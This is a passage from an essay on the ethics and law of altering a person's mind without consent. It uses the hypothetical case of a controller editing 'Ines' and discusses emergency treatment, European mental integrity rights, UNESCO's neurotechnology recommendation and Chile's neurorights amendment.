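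This is the closest thing to a defence of the controller's method, but it depends on the claim that enhancement should be compulsory. People usually support that claim by citing the catastrophic harm that badly motivated people could do to everyone else, and Ines poses no such danger. Secrecy also makes force unnecessary only because it prevents her from resisting, and she would have resisted for good reason.

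### People who cannot decide

Emergency treatment is the easiest kind of nonconsensual alteration to defend. Douglas imagines a doctor who holds down a delirious patient and injects a calming drug. The patient had agreed to this shortly before, while competent, so the doctor probably infringes no right. Most emergency patients have made no such agreement. Doctors treat them because waiting would be dangerous and the patients can't decide for themselves.

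This defence covers the ill Ines if depression has made her unable to decide. It supports treating her illness, but not an edit that also settles what she will say once she can answer. It does not extend to a competent person such as the principled Ines, whom the controller can ask and who has been giving her answer for decades.

Some laws go further. England's mental health law, for example, lets doctors give certain treatments to detained patients who competently refuse them. But the patient must have a mental disorder, and the principled Ines has none.

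The controller's remaining argument is that the benefit is large enough to justify the edit. But doctors generally may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, even if the operation would certainly save the patient's life. If a benefit that large doesn't justify cutting into someone's body, it is hard to see why it would justify altering her mind. One could argue that both should be allowed, but then the controller would be asking for much more than an exception for edits.

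### Legal protection and its exceptions

Criminal law does little to protect the edited Ines's mind itself. In England, psychological injury can count as bodily harm, but Douglas and Forsberg explain that it must amount to a recognisable psychiatric illness, supported by expert evidence. The edited Ines has no such illness. If the controller touched her during the edit, she might have a better case about the touching than about the loss of a wish she had held for decades.

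European human rights law is more promising. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights explicitly protects mental integrity, and the European Court of Human Rights treats it as part of the right to private life. An interference must have "sufficiently adverse" effects. Ligthart asks whether making someone happier could count, which the court hasn't clearly settled. The threshold for bodily integrity is low, since even swabbing the inside of someone's cheek without consent is enough. Ligthart argues against requiring harm, partly because that could leave people unprotected against secret brain stimulation that makes them happier.

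A government may infringe this right if the law allows it and the infringement is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim, such as protecting health. "Medical necessity" can justify treatment without consent, which might cover the ill Ines but would be hard to apply to the principled one. Human rights law mainly binds governments, so it might not apply to a private controller.

UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. According to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*, it isn't legally binding, but it says people should be free to choose whether to use neurotechnology or be subject to it. The Sociable's *UN finalizes neurotech ethics draft, to be adopted at General Conference* (2025) quotes that year's May draft, which included a right to refuse or withdraw at any time. If a person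 couldn't consent, the draft required authorisation from a guardian or legal representative, and treatment in the person's best interests.

A 2026 guide from three of UNESCO's national commissions also mentions that, in life-threatening emergencies, data about a person's nervous system may be collected and used without their explicit agreement. This exception doesn't permit treating a competent person against their will. The guide defines neurotechnology as devices, systems and procedures that interact with the nervous system, so a controller who edited Ines with a drug might argue that the Recommendation didn't apply.

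Chile went further in 2021 by amending its constitution. ArentFox Schiff's *Neural Rights* describes the amendment as protecting brain activity and information derived from it. The amendment has no exception for treatment, and it leaves the conditions for using technology on people to ordinary legislation.

In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company that makes brain-scanning headsets, to delete its data about the brain activity of Guido Girardi, a former senator who had helped to initiate the amendment. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* reports the court's finding that storing and commercialising the data had violated his physical and psychic integrity as well as his privacy. Because the headset had only recorded Girardi's brain activity, the court didn't have to decide when someone may change another person's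 mind, or when doctors may do so without consent.
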